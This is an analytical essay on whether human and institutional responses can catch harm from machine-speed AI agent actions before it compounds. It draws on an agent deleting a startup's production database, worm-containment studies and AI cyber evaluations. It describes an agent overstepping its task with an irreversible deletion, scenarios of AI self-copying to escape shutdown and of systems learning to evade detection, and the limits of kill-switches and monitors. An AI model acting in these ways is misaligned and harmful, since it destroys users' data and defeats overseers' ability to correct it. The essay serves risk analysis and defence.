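# Human and institutional response times compared with machine-speed AI action

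## The claim that harm from short AI actions will be caught in time

Many people expect that if an AI system does something harmful in a short burst, someone will notice, stop it and undo the damage before it grows. This is easy to believe from experience with ordinary office computing. If a program deletes a table of customer records, an employee reports it, an administrator restores the previous night's backup, and work continues.

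Something close to this happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, a startup making software for car rental businesses. An AI coding tool, Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database (the live one its customers depended on) and the backups. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, which drew on the founder's account, a single command deleted everything, and the outage lasted 30 hours. Early messages from the hosting company, Railway, suggested that the data was permanently lost, but Railway soon restored it, apparently in full, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

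### AI agents and brief episodes

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to take a series of actions towards a task. A model that only answers questions is not an agent, but it becomes one when a developer connects it to tools for running commands, sending messages or making payments, and lets it choose each step based on the result of the last. People oversee agents only in a limited or intermittent way, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) note in *Regulating AI Agents*, a legal study of how the European Union's AI Act applies to them.

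Agents are useful because they can choose their own steps, but those steps can cause harm that nobody asked for. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes goal autonomy, which the human user keeps, from solution autonomy, which the user hands over. Nobody at PocketOS set the goal of deleting a database. The agent deleted it as a step towards fixing an unrelated problem.

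A brief episode is a stretch of AI action that lasts seconds to hours before the system stops or someone stops it. The time limit applies only to the action, so the nine seconds at PocketOS count as a brief episode even though they caused more than a day of outage. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a slower failure, in an experiment where Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine for a month. Claude sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and ended the month at a loss. The staff had weeks in which they could see what was going wrong.

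### The argument and its five premises

Spelled out, the expectation is an argument. Suppose an AI agent does something harmful in a brief episode. Then:

1. (Noticing) Someone, or some system able to respond, learns of the harm.
2. (Responding) Someone with both the authority and the means to intervene does so, in person or through a rule set up beforehand.
3. (Stopping) The harmful action halts, along with anything the agent left running.
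4. (Reversing) Somebody restores the state that existed before the harm.
5. (Timing) All of this happens before the harm compounds, that is, before earlier harm starts producing more of it.

So people undo the harm from a brief episode before it grows.

The conclusion depends on all of these conditions. Suppose an agent changes a supplier's bank account number in a payments file and finishes its task, and nobody notices. The file looks normal, so money goes to the wrong place until an auditor happens on the change months later. The company may have excellent staff and backups, but they can't help until someone knows about the problem.

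A response can fail because the person who sees the alert can't act on it. A night-shift technician, for example, may not have permission to shut the account down, while the manager who does is asleep. Turning off the original system also does little once copies of it are running elsewhere. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a report on whether AI systems might permanently disempower humanity, gives the example of a system that has hacked into an unknown number of computers around the world and copied itself onto them.

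An administrator can close a leak of medical records, but cannot reverse the harm by making strangers forget what they have read. A response can also be too slow even when everything else works. If a malicious program spreads from each infected machine to several more, staff may notice it, have the authority to act, and be able to clean any machine and restore its files, but still fail to contain it because it reaches new machines faster than they clean infected ones. Whether they contain it depends on how long the barriers to its spread hold compared with how long the response takes.

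An argument that needs all five premises to hold is more fragile than it looks, because it can't be more reliable than its least reliable premise. If each premise had a 90% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, all five would hold only about 59% of the time. The 90% is an illustration, and nobody has good figures for the actual probabilities.

PocketOS recovered, though not comfortably. The failure was obvious, since a rental platform stops working without its database. But the agent had finished before anyone could have read the first line of an alert, so the only remedy was to reverse the deletion, and the means of doing that lay with Railway, not the founder. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, explains that the company's dashboard already held deletions for 48 hours so that users could undo them, while the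 older programming interface that the agent used carried them out immediately. The same command also made the backups look unavailable on screen. Railway also keeps offsite copies to protect against hardware failure and natural disaster. Waiting for recovery did not make the deletion spread, because deleted records do not go on to delete other records.

The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) shows how much depended on that one premise. The incident entry is dated 27 April, the day the founder announced the recovery, and lists "significant data loss". Without the restoration, that would have been the final outcome. Even with it, the rental businesses still lost 30 hours.

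That leftover harm points to a weaker version of the claim, which many people may have in mind. It requires only that people notice the action and stop it early enough to keep the damage small, even if they cannot undo all of it. That would be enough to rule out catastrophe. But the damage would have to stay small in the worst episodes as well as the typical ones, and everyday experience, such as restoring databases, is poor evidence about the worst ones.

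### Why the claim matters

If the claim holds, a catastrophe requires an AI system that acts for a long time and evades correction throughout. It would have to hide from monitoring and survive attempts to turn it off, while each day gave people another chance to find it. This would be hard, and anyone who doubts that an AI could do it has a reason to be fairly calm.

If the claim is false, an AI system could cause a catastrophe even if it acted only briefly and did nothing afterwards to conceal itself. This would not make such a catastrophe likely, since the system would still need the access and ability to do that much harm in the time it had. But it would remove one common reason for setting the possibility aside.

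### The case for expecting recovery

The fullest optimistic case is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. It treats AI as a general-purpose technology comparable to electricity or the internet, and as a tool that people can and should keep under control. Narayanan and Kapoor do not put forward the five premises and might well object to such a sweeping conclusion, but their optimism relies on several of the premises.

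Their example is a robot whose owner tells it to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. A robot that took this literally might ignore traffic laws or steal, which they write would lead to "immediate shutdown and redesign". The example assumes that organisations don't give a system consequential decisions until it has performed reliably where less is at stake. On this view, a burst of harmful actions should come early, in a setting where it can do little damage.

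Narayanan and Kapoor also think that speed matters less than people suppose, because most tasks do not require fast reactions. For the few that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools to handle the fast part while people keep control of the whole. For AI, they recommend similar safeguards from other branches of engineering. Circuit breakers halt operations automatically when some measure crosses a preset limit. Stock markets added new ones after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in share prices that very fast automated trading probably contributed to. Least privilege means giving a system only the access its task requires. Designers can also make it possible to undo actions that change something.

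Railway's changes after the PocketOS deletion resemble the measures on this list. It extended the 48-hour delay to the interface the agent had used and promised to make it clearer how much access each credential grants. Abdelwahab sums up the approach as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". The case supports Narayanan and Kapoor in one respect, since the remedy was familiar and easy to apply. It also shows a weakness, because Railway already had the delay but had not applied it to the interface the agent used.

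For harms that get past such devices, Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience, which they define, following Marchant and Stevens, as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". It means preparing before harm occurs to limit the damage when it does. They prefer it to nonproliferation, the attempt to limit who can obtain powerful AI, which they consider unenforceable and liable to create single points of failure. Resilience is a weaker goal than reversal, because a society can absorb a shock and keep working without restoring what it lost.

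The essay excludes military AI. It also acknowledges that an agent controlling almost every consumer device might cause catastrophically widespread data loss, and gives this as a reason to prevent such concentrations of power.

A year later, the writer Derek Thompson accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's account of AI's slow effect on jobs but not their relative calm about its dangers. Their reply, the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, concedes that slow adoption by organisations offers no protection against attackers, who can skip the adoption process. When worms (programs that spread by themselves through networks) first appeared, attackers had the advantage for a while, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI may upset the balance between attackers and defenders again, putting schools,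 hospitals and power grids at real risk, and they call government efforts on resilience so far underwhelming.

They are confident because defenders then improved browsers and operating systems, paid people to report flaws and got better at installing fixes, all without restricting access to computers. This is a serious precedent for recovery over the long run, but the worms did billions of dollars of damage along the way. In the terms used above, timing failed and much of the harm was not reversed, but society carried on. How reassuring this is depends on whether the worst AI episodes would be about as bad as the worst worms.

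### Doubts about correction, stops and rollbacks

Carlsmith is less confident. He thinks that humanity's corrective efforts might well be enough to avert catastrophe, but sees no guarantee. He uses "correction" to mean that people notice an AI system seeking power in unintended ways and prevent it from gaining or keeping that power. Some correction should be easy, as when a laboratory notices that a system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down, but hunting for copies of a system on unknown computers is hard. Correction includes noticing, responding and stopping, but not reversal, so it corresponds to the weaker version of the claim.

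A related hope is that people will catch and learn from "warning shots", early misbehaviour in comparatively weak systems. Learning enough from one harm to prevent the next may take years, whereas catching a harm in time may mean dealing with it within hours. Carlsmith quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel for the optimistic view that, if progress is gradual, people should notice a real problem well before it becomes catastrophic, and presumably won't press ahead with systems that keep failing.

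Carlsmith finds this too hopeful, because recognising a problem does not solve it and some fixes only hide it. A developer who penalises a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that people detect. Some companies or governments will press on anyway, for profit or advantage. He compares this to climate change, where the first calculations date from 1896, a scientific consensus formed in the 1980s and the problem is still growing. He also expects warning shots to become rarer as systems grow more capable, whether or not they have become safer, because a more capable system can better predict which attempts people would detect and correct. A long run of successful corrections therefore does not show that systems are safe, since it could also mean that they have stopped making the attempts that people catch.

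Gardhouse and colleagues object to kill-switches and rollbacks for reasons that do not depend on speed. They agree that speed is a problem for live oversight, since people struggle to follow agents that operate at superhuman speed and scale, especially when several agents interact. But a kill-switch shuts a system down when certain events occur, so somebody has to anticipate and specify those events in advance, which is often impossible for an agent working in novel situations. A rollback returns a system to an earlier "safe state", and there may be no such state to return to after a consequential and irreversible action. If Gardhouse and colleagues are right, slowing agents down would make them easier to watch but would still leave gaps in both tools.

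They also find a gap in responding. The AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee and interrupt them, but it puts only minimal obligations on the organisations that run the systems to put those oversight measures into practice. Reed and colleagues argue more broadly that regulators assume whoever is responsible for an activity understands and controls its risks, whereas with agents that knowledge is scattered among the developer, the firms that adapt the model and the user. They conclude that supervision after the fact "becomes ineffective as a risk management tool". PocketOS was a small example, since three different companies supplied the model, the coding tool and the database hosting.

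Neither side wants a person to approve every step. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that such approval would turn into rubber-stamping or lose out to less safe competitors, and Gardhouse and colleagues observe that close oversight can undermine the point of having an agent. They disagree about monitoring that calls in a person or triggers a stop only when something goes wrong, and therefore about whether anyone can say beforehand what "wrong" will look like. In the PocketOS case, it would have been easy to write a rule that holds any command to delete a production database. Gardhouse and colleagues worry about actions that no rule covers because nobody anticipated them.

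## The time condition for stopping harm

Even a monitor that recognised every kind of harmful action would be of little use if the stop came too late. Computer security has had a simple way of stating this timing premise since the late 1990s. In *Time-based security explained* (1998), the consultant Winn Schwartau proposed measuring security in units of time, and he published a book on the idea, *Time Based Security*, in 1999.

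### Protection, detection and reaction

Schwartau was arguing against what he calls "fortress mentality", the habit of relying on high walls to keep attackers out. Nobody can say how long a firewall will hold against a method of attack that appeared yesterday, but anyone can time an alarm and the response to it. His rule uses three lengths of time:

- Protection time (P) is how long the existing barriers hold an attacker back from the harm. For a bank vault, it is the time a cutting torch of a given temperature needs to burn through the metal.
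- Detection time (D) runs from the first harmful action until someone or something able to respond learns of it.
- Reaction time (R) runs from detection until the harmful action stops.

A system is secure if P > D + R, where P is how long its barriers hold, D is how long it takes to notice an attack, and R is how long it then takes to stop it. If the barriers don't hold at all, P is zero and the attacker has unrestricted access for an exposure time E = D + R. If they hold for a while but not long enough, the exposure is shorter by P, so E = D + R − P.

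Schwartau's example in IAnewsletter (2001), a US military newsletter on information security, is a robbery at a jewellery shop. One hammer blow breaks the plate-glass window, so P = 0. The shop's sensors detect the crash within a second, so D = 1 second. The alarm then takes 20 seconds to dial the police, who spend 20 seconds checking that the call looks real and another 20 sending a car. The drive takes between one and four minutes. The robbers plan for the shortest drive, so R = 120 seconds. The exposure is 121 seconds.

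The exact boundary between detection and reaction matters little. A window sensor can't make an arrest, so on a strict reading of the definitions, detection lasts until the police receive the call at 21 seconds. Reaction then takes the other 100 seconds, and the total is still 121 seconds.

The time at which the clocks start matters much more. A vault door that takes four hours to cut gives four hours of protection only if something raises the alarm when the cutting begins. If the only sensor is inside the vault, the burglars finish cutting before anyone starts to respond, and the exposure is the full D + R. Similarly, if an AI agent spends an hour trying passwords on a locked system, the lock gives defenders that hour to respond only if the failed attempts alert someone.

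Schwartau supposes that software on a computer network detects an intrusion in 10 seconds and takes 2 minutes to notify an administrator, who needs 5 minutes to reach a keyboard and 2 more to fix the problem. The total is 9 minutes and 10 seconds, and he regards these figures as optimistic. He says notification alone can take as long as 64 hours, which is the time from 5 p.m. on a Friday to 9 a.m. on a Monday.

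The rule assumes all these times are fixed, but a defender may catch one intruder in a minute and the next in a month. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) uses probabilities to account for this variation. An attacker has to get through n barriers, each of which takes time τ, while defenders discover intruders at a constant average rate λ and remove them. The attacker's chance of getting through every barrier undiscovered is e^(−λτn). Since τn is the total protection time and 1/λ is the average time to discovery, the chance depends only on the ratio of the two. If they are equal, the attacker succeeds 37% of the time. If protection lasts twice as long as the average time to discovery, the attacker still succeeds 14% of the time, and the chance falls below 1% only when protection lasts about five times as long. A defender who narrowly satisfies Schwartau's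 rule on average is therefore not very secure.

### What happens during the exposure

Schwartau's rule gives the length of the exposure but not the amount of harm done in that time. He leaves the question "How much can they steal in two minutes?" to accountants and insurers. When he asks how much damage an intruder could do to a network in just over nine minutes, he answers, "Only you can come up with that answer".

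This is reasonable for a jewellery shop, since the robbers can't take more than the stock. An AI agent with access to a company's systems might cause anything from no loss to ruin in nine minutes, depending largely on how the harm grows with time.

Some harm is complete at the first action, so a faster response doesn't reduce it. At PocketOS, staff who responded within a minute would have found the database just as empty as staff who responded the next day. Lengthening the protection time, P, does reduce this kind of harm. Railway's 48-hour hold on deletions provides a P of 48 hours before the loss becomes final, which is enough to cover a night but not Schwartau's unattended weekend.

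Other harm grows steadily. With the altered bank account number, the company loses another month's payments for each month that nobody notices. The total harm is the rate of loss multiplied by the exposure, so halving the response time halves the harm.

Growth can be fast even at a constant rate. In November 2025 a malicious program called Shai-Hulud spread through npm, a public library of software packages, stealing access keys and posting them in online repositories. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Shai-Hulud Worm Spells Trouble For npm Users* reported that the security firm Wiz was finding 1,000 new repositories every 30 minutes. At that rate there would be 2,000 after one hour and 4,000 after two. This single reading doesn't show whether the rate was constant or still rising.

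Harm can also compound. A worm is the standard case, since every computer it infects tries to infect others. But harm that spreads by itself doesn't always compound. In the experiments in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), an attack passed between 30 AI agents through the files and other material they shared. It eventually reached most of the agents, whichever model they ran on, but the growth was roughly linear, at about one new agent every two time steps. The pace depended on how often the agents exchanged material, so having more infected agents did not speed it up much. With one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, the spread was slower and levelled off at between 60% and 80% of the agents. Whether a self-copying harm compounds therefore has to be measured.

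### How compounding harm grows during a response

Suppose that a compounding harm has a doubling time of T. After one doubling time there is twice as much of it as at the start, after two there is four times as much, and after n doublings there is 2^n times as much. If the barriers give no protection, the harm grows for the whole response time, D + R, which contains (D + R)/T doublings. So between the first harmful action and the stop, the harm multiplies by

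growth factor = 2^((D + R)/T).

If a response takes two hours and the harm doubles every 40 minutes, the harm doubles three times in that period and becomes 8 times as large. If it doubles every 10 minutes, it doubles twelve times and becomes 4,096 times as large. Doubling four times as fast therefore makes the final harm 512 times larger than it would have been at the slower rate.

If the defenders respond in one hour instead of two, the factor falls from 8 to about 2.8 with the 40-minute doubling time, and from 4,096 to 64 with the 10-minute doubling time. Halving the response time always reduces the factor to its square root, so responding an hour sooner makes a bigger difference when the harm compounds faster.

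A worm's exponential growth can't continue indefinitely, because more and more of the vulnerable computers it finds are already infected. When 1% of the vulnerable computers are infected, 99% of those the worm finds are new victims, but when half are infected, only half are. If i is the infected fraction and β is the number of vulnerable computers that each infected one finds per unit of time, i grows at a rate of βi(1 − i). While i is small, this growth is almost exactly exponential, with a doubling time of ln(2)/β, or about 0.69/β. As i approaches 1, growth slows toward zero, so a graph of i over time looks like a stretched S.

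The table applies this to a company with 500 vulnerable computers, one of which is infected at the start.

| Response time | Doubling time | Growth factor without limits | Computers infected, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 40 minutes | 2.8 | 3 |
| 2 hours | 40 minutes | 8 | 8 |
| 1 hour | 10 minutes | 64 | 57 |
| 2 hours | 10 minutes | 4,096 | 446 |
| 4 hours | 10 minutes | about 17 million | 500 |

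The last three rows show that cutting the response from four hours to two, which would be a considerable achievement for a security team, saves only 54 computers. Cutting it from two hours to one saves another 389. Where a harm compounds quickly, a defender can keep improving for a long time while preventing little additional harm, until the response is fast enough to arrive before the targets run out.

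Growth can also slow because the copies compete with each other. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that Slammer, a worm that appeared in January 2003, initially doubled every 8.5 seconds. It infected at least 75,000 computers. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), a later article by the same team, explains that the copies were competing for network capacity after about three minutes, and that the worm had infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Many sites began blocking it within an hour, which relieved the congestion but did not limit the spread, because almost all the vulnerable machines were already infected.

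### How soon a defender must block self-spreading code

*Internet Quarantine*, by Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003), is the most direct study of how fast a response has to be. They started from Code Red, a worm that infected almost 360,000 computers over fourteen hours in July 2001, and asked how soon a defence would have to act to contain a similar worm.

Their model uses the growth equation above. In the simulation, 360,000 vulnerable computers are scattered among the 4.3 billion possible internet addresses of the time. Each infected computer tries ten random addresses a second and immediately infects any vulnerable computer it hits. Moore and colleagues' "reaction time" covers detecting an infection, telling everyone about it and switching on the block, so it corresponds to the whole response time, D + R. They count containment as completely effective if no more than 1% of the vulnerable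 computers are infected after 24 hours.

They also require the defence to achieve this in 95 outbreaks out of 100, because a worm that finds a few victims by luck in its first minutes stays ahead from then on. After four hours without any defence, the average outbreak had reached 55% of the vulnerable computers, but containing 95 outbreaks out of 100 meant planning for 80%.

Moore and colleagues compared two ways of blocking the worm. Address blacklisting means keeping a list of infected computers and ignoring everything they send. It works with ordinary equipment and needs no knowledge of the worm, but each newly infected computer has to be added to the list separately. Content filtering means finding a pattern in the worm's code and discarding any message that contains it. A pattern taken from one infection can block every copy, but defenders need a way to produce it quickly, and the filter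 fails against a worm that keeps changing its code.

With blacklisting, the response time had to be under 20 minutes. With content filtering, it could be almost 2 hours.

The 20-minute limit follows from the simulation's set-up. About one address in 11,900 belongs to a vulnerable computer, so an infected computer trying ten addresses a second finds its first victim after about 20 minutes. If the blacklist cuts off infected computers sooner, each infects fewer than one other on average, and the outbreak dies out. If the blacklist takes longer, each infects more than one other on average, and the worm eventually reaches every vulnerable computer. With a response time of two hours or more, the worm infected them all within the simulation's 24 hours.

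Content filtering has no such threshold. The worm spreads freely until the filter comes on and then stops everywhere, so the damage depends on how far the infection has moved along its S-shaped growth curve by then. Responding in four hours instead of two still limited the infection to half of the vulnerable computers.

The time limits shrink in proportion as worms get faster. If each infected computer tries 100 addresses a second, blacklisting has to act within 3 minutes to keep the infection to 10%, and content filtering within 18 minutes. (A later passage of the paper ties the 18 minutes to a 1% infection limit, but 10% fits the other results better.) At 1,000 addresses a second, even content filtering has only 2 minutes. For the original worm, which tried 10 addresses a second, slides on the same work from CAIDA, the internet measurement group Moore belonged to, allow 25 minutes for blacklisting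 and 3 hours for filtering. These times are longer than the paper's because they are for a limit of 10% infected, not 1%.

In the slides' simulations, the worm can double the same number of times before filtering must be in place at either attempt rate. With ten attempts a second, it doubles about every 14 minutes at first, so the 3 hours allowed for filtering contain 13 doublings. With 100 attempts a second, it doubles about every 83 seconds, and the 18 minutes allowed also contain 13 doublings.

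All these figures assume that every computer on the internet takes part in the defence. When Moore and colleagues dropped this assumption, they found that no response was quick enough to contain a fast worm. Filters run by the 100 best-connected network operators would cover 99.7% of the routes between networks. Even when these filters came on in under a second, a worm making 100 attempts a second still reached at least 18% of its targets, because it kept spreading through the uncovered routes. A fast response therefore helps much less if it leaves some copies able to carry on, since an incomplete block slows compounding harm but doesn't stop it.

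The simulation is more than twenty years old and describes a worm that picks its targets at random. The real Code Red also spread more slowly than the simulated version, with infections doubling about every 37 minutes. The limits of 20 minutes and 2 hours are therefore mostly of historical interest. The scaling should stay useful longer, because it follows from exponential growth and doesn't depend on the number of computers or how they connect.

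### The ratio of response time to doubling time

When harm compounds, the multiple by which it grows before it is stopped depends on the response time divided by the doubling time, which gives the number of doublings. A two-hour response works well against a harm that doubles every day but is far too slow for one that doubles every minute. The total damage also depends on how large the harm was at the start and how much there is to lose.

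A response can take much longer than the AI's action and still meet the time condition. Suppose an agent misreads an instruction and creates 100,000 empty files in a test folder in two seconds, and an employee finds and deletes the folder 15 hours later. The response took 27,000 times as long as the action, but the delay caused no harm because empty files don't produce more empty files. Speed alone isn't dangerous, since ordinary computers have long acted faster than people can respond without causing disaster.

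Slow harm can be worse than fast harm if it stays hidden for long enough. Suppose a malicious program doubles its reach only once a week but goes unnoticed for twelve weeks. It will have grown to 4,096 times its original reach, as would harm that doubles every 10 minutes and is stopped after two hours. Moore and colleagues mention designs for "surreptitious" worms, which hide in normal network traffic to avoid detection. An attacker can increase the number of doublings by spreading faster or by staying hidden for longer, and a defence designed only against fast spread doesn't address the second method.

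AI-driven attacks need not be fast either. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that used an AI model to devise a separate attack for each computer it encountered, and released it in an isolated network of 33 machines. Over seven days with no response, it copied itself to 20.4 of them on average. If it started from one machine, it doubled about every day and a half. Growth was probably faster at first, when more targets were left. Even so, a response within two hours would probably have caught it on its first machine or two.

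A short doubling time may shorten the detection time, because fast harm tends to be conspicuous, but it doesn't shorten the reaction time. Suppose that people notice a worm only when it has infected 100 computers. Detection then always comes after the same number of doublings, so extra speed gives the attacker no advantage up to that point. But the worm keeps growing while people react. If they take an hour, a worm that doubles every 40 minutes grows from 100 computers to about 280, and one that doubles every 10 minutes grows to 6,400.

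It also does not cover an attack that is conspicuous only briefly. Slammer was easy to notice because it flooded networks for hours. *Inside the Slammer Worm* points out that if the worm had spread for only ten minutes and then stopped, identifying the attack would probably have taken hours or days, and many of the infected machines might never have been found. They could have stayed dormant and done harm later. Although the spread would have ended in minutes, the exposure would have lasted until someone found and cleaned the machines.

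Defenders can also lengthen the doubling time. Moore and colleagues discuss a proposal to limit how quickly each computer can open connections to machines it has not contacted before. If every computer did this, it could slow a worm by up to a factor of ten without much inconvenience to legitimate users. The worm would still grow exponentially, but raising the doubling time from 10 minutes to 100 would reduce its growth during a two-hour response from a factor of 4,096 to about 2.3. With the original doubling time, a security team would have to respond in 12 minutes to get the same result.

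Lohn suggests in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) that defenders could require a person's approval before dangerous operations, such as encrypting a disk or transferring very large files. This would reduce productivity somewhat, but it would add protection time and wouldn't depend on anyone noticing an attack first.

If AI speeds up attackers and defenders equally, the ratio between their speeds stays the same. In Lohn's model of barriers, making both sides ten times faster leaves the outcome of any single attack unchanged. But faster attackers can also make more attempts in a year. A company that stops 99 out of 100 attacks suffers one successful attack a year if it faces a hundred, and ten if it faces a thousand. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models each software flaw as a race between the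 people fixing it and the people exploiting it, and shows that the number of successful attacks in a given period can rise even when AI helps both sides equally.

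## How fast AI systems act, and what slows them down

How long a barrier holds depends partly on who is attacking it. Defences that would take a person a week to get through might take an AI system an afternoon, so a response that used to arrive in time could arrive too late. AI systems are often said to act at machine speed, meaning that computation and network delays set the pace and no step waits for a person to read or decide. People use the phrase for several different advantages, and a system can have one without the others.

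### What makes an AI system fast

Suppose that a technician has to check 600 computers for out-of-date software, at ten minutes each. That is 100 hours of work. At eight hours a day, a technician who starts on a Monday finishes in the middle of the third week. An AI system could finish sooner for any of four reasons:

- Faster single steps. If each check takes one minute instead of ten, the work takes 10 hours.
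- Many copies working at once. Twenty copies, each as slow as the technician, need 5 hours.
- No pauses for sleep, weekends or handing over to a colleague. One copy at the technician's pace, starting at nine on Monday morning, finishes at one on Friday afternoon.
- Preparation in advance. If somebody did the checks last month and kept the results, looking them up takes seconds, although the work itself took as long as ever.

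These advantages can combine. Twenty copies that each need a minute per computer finish in half an hour.

In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, recorded OpenAI's GPT-5.5 taking 10 minutes and 22 seconds to solve a puzzle that could take a human expert about 12 hours, according to Digital Today. The puzzle was to work out how a program functions from its finished code. The model was about 70 times faster, but this was only one task, and probably a favourable one, since solving it didn't depend on anyone else's actions.

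AI models act faster than people but slower than ordinary programs. The Slammer worm, which contained no AI, doubled its infections thousands of times faster than the AI-driven worm that Guan and colleagues built. At PocketOS, an AI model emptied the database in nine seconds, but that had little to do with the model's speed, since a person who typed the same command would have emptied it just as quickly.

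The best-documented case of many copies of an AI model working at once is a spying campaign from September 2025. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how a group the company believes is sponsored by the Chinese state used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to target roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Claude worked on several targets in parallel and kept a separate record of each.

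At the peak it made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this the next day. 5,000 requests take almost half an hour at three a second, but only a few seconds at thousands a second. Even the corrected rate doesn't show how fast any one copy was working, because thirty copies that each made a request every ten seconds would also produce three a second.

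AI systems also gain a smaller advantage from working without pauses. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so a system that never stops does about four times as much work in a week at the same pace. It also saves the time people lose picking up where they or a colleague left off. Anthropic found that Claude kept track of its work across sessions that spanned several days, so the operators could resume a campaign without reconstructing what Claude had already done.

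Criminals often divide the work, with one group breaking into a company and another using the access to extort money. *M-Trends 2026*, the annual report of Google's security firm Mandiant, gives the median time between the break-in and the hand-off to the second group as more than 8 hours in 2022 and 22 seconds in 2025 (Kutscher, 2026). Preparation explains this drop by a factor of about 1,300, rather than anyone working that much faster. The first group now increasingly installs the second group's preferred tools during the break-in, so there is nothing left to deliver afterwards.

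The 22 seconds are therefore not a measure of AI speed, and Mandiant does not present them as one. It does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, and says most successful intrusions still came from basic human and organisational failures. The change still matters to defenders, because an alert about minor malware used to leave them a working day to respond before the second group arrived. Kutscher now advises treating such alerts as urgent.

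### What the security companies have timed

Most published figures on the speed of real attacks come from companies that sell protection against them. These companies see far more break-ins than academic researchers do, and Mandiant's figures draw on more than 500,000 hours of investigations. But the companies mainly see attacks on their own customers, choose which numbers to publicise, and benefit if readers conclude that faster tools are needed.

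Every figure in the table comes from a company that sells security products. CrowdStrike (2026) covers break-ins during 2025. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2026) covers July 2025 to June 2026, and Microsoft also sells the systems its security products protect. The Rapid7 figure appears in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure*.

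| Time | Clock starts | Clock stops | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 minutes on average, 27 seconds at the fastest | Intruder has a first machine | Intruder reaches a second (breakout time) | CrowdStrike |
| Within 4 minutes, in one case | Intruder gets in | Data theft begins | CrowdStrike |
| As little as 24 hours, for one criminal group | Group exploits a flaw in a web-facing system | Group deploys ransomware | Microsoft |
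| 5.3 hours (median) | A newly launched cloud program starts running | Someone first tries to exploit it | Microsoft |
| Under 24 hours (median) | Discovery of a flaw | A usable attack exists | Microsoft |
| 5 days (median) | Publication of a flaw | The US government lists it as exploited | Infosecurity Magazine, for Rapid7 |
| Minus 7 days (estimated mean) | Release of a fix | Attackers exploit the flaw | Kutscher |

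Only the first three rows describe what happens after a break-in. The others describe how soon attacks begin, which affects whether a barrier is in place when an attacker arrives. They also measure different intervals, so they can't be compared to show a trend. Rapid7's five days, down from 8.5 a year earlier, include the time the US agency took to confirm the attacks and update its list. Mandiant's figure is negative because attackers were often using a flaw before the software's maker had released a fix, which even slow attackers could do.

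Breakout time comes closest to measuring the pace of an intrusion. CrowdStrike describes the 2025 average as a 65% increase in speed, which implies that the 2024 average was about 48 minutes. The average covers only intruders who reached a second machine, and leaves out those who got stuck or were caught on the first.

CrowdStrike attributes the acceleration to AI, but its announcement does not give separate times for intrusions with and without AI, and Mandiant's judgement of the same year suggests otherwise. Criminals evidently became faster in 2025, but it is unclear how much of this was due to AI.

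How long an attack takes is also easy to confuse with how often attacks happen. The 27-second figure is the time one intruder needed on one occasion. In CRN's *Automating More Security Decisions Key To Keeping Up With AI Attacks*, Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike follows it with the remark that defenders face a "potential breach every 30 seconds", which describes how often attacks happen.

Coker (2026), in *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*, reports Microsoft's finding that AI has cut the time attackers need after a break-in to find passwords, move between machines and take data out, from days to minutes. Coker doesn't give the number of minutes or the share of attacks affected. Microsoft also says that the volume of AI-run attacks is still low and that people still provide meaningful direction in most of the complex intrusions it has observed.

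Some claims rest on less evidence. In December 2026 the head of Miggo Security, which sells protection against attacks on unpatched flaws, said that attackers now take four hours to go from first scouting a company to taking it over. *AI-accelerated attacks demand mitigation now, patching later* (Stevens, 2026) reports the remark without data. The figure is believable because one of AISI's tests produced a time not much longer, but nobody was defending the network in that test.

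### Hours of work in attacks run by AI

AISI, which sells no security products, tests AI models on simulated company networks. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the first time a model took over one of these networks, in April 2026. The network was small and weakly defended, and taking it over required 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt.

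A much harder network, called Zero Energy, followed eight months later. It followed many of the practices that security experts recommend and, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), had no deliberately planted way in, unlike the April network. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, with a median of 42.6 hours. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

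These times are much longer than 27 seconds. An intruder who moves to a second machine has completed one step, whereas the models had to gain administrative control of a protected part of the network and do original research along the way. The 20-hour estimate for a human applies only to the easier April network, so it can't show how much faster than a person the models were in December.

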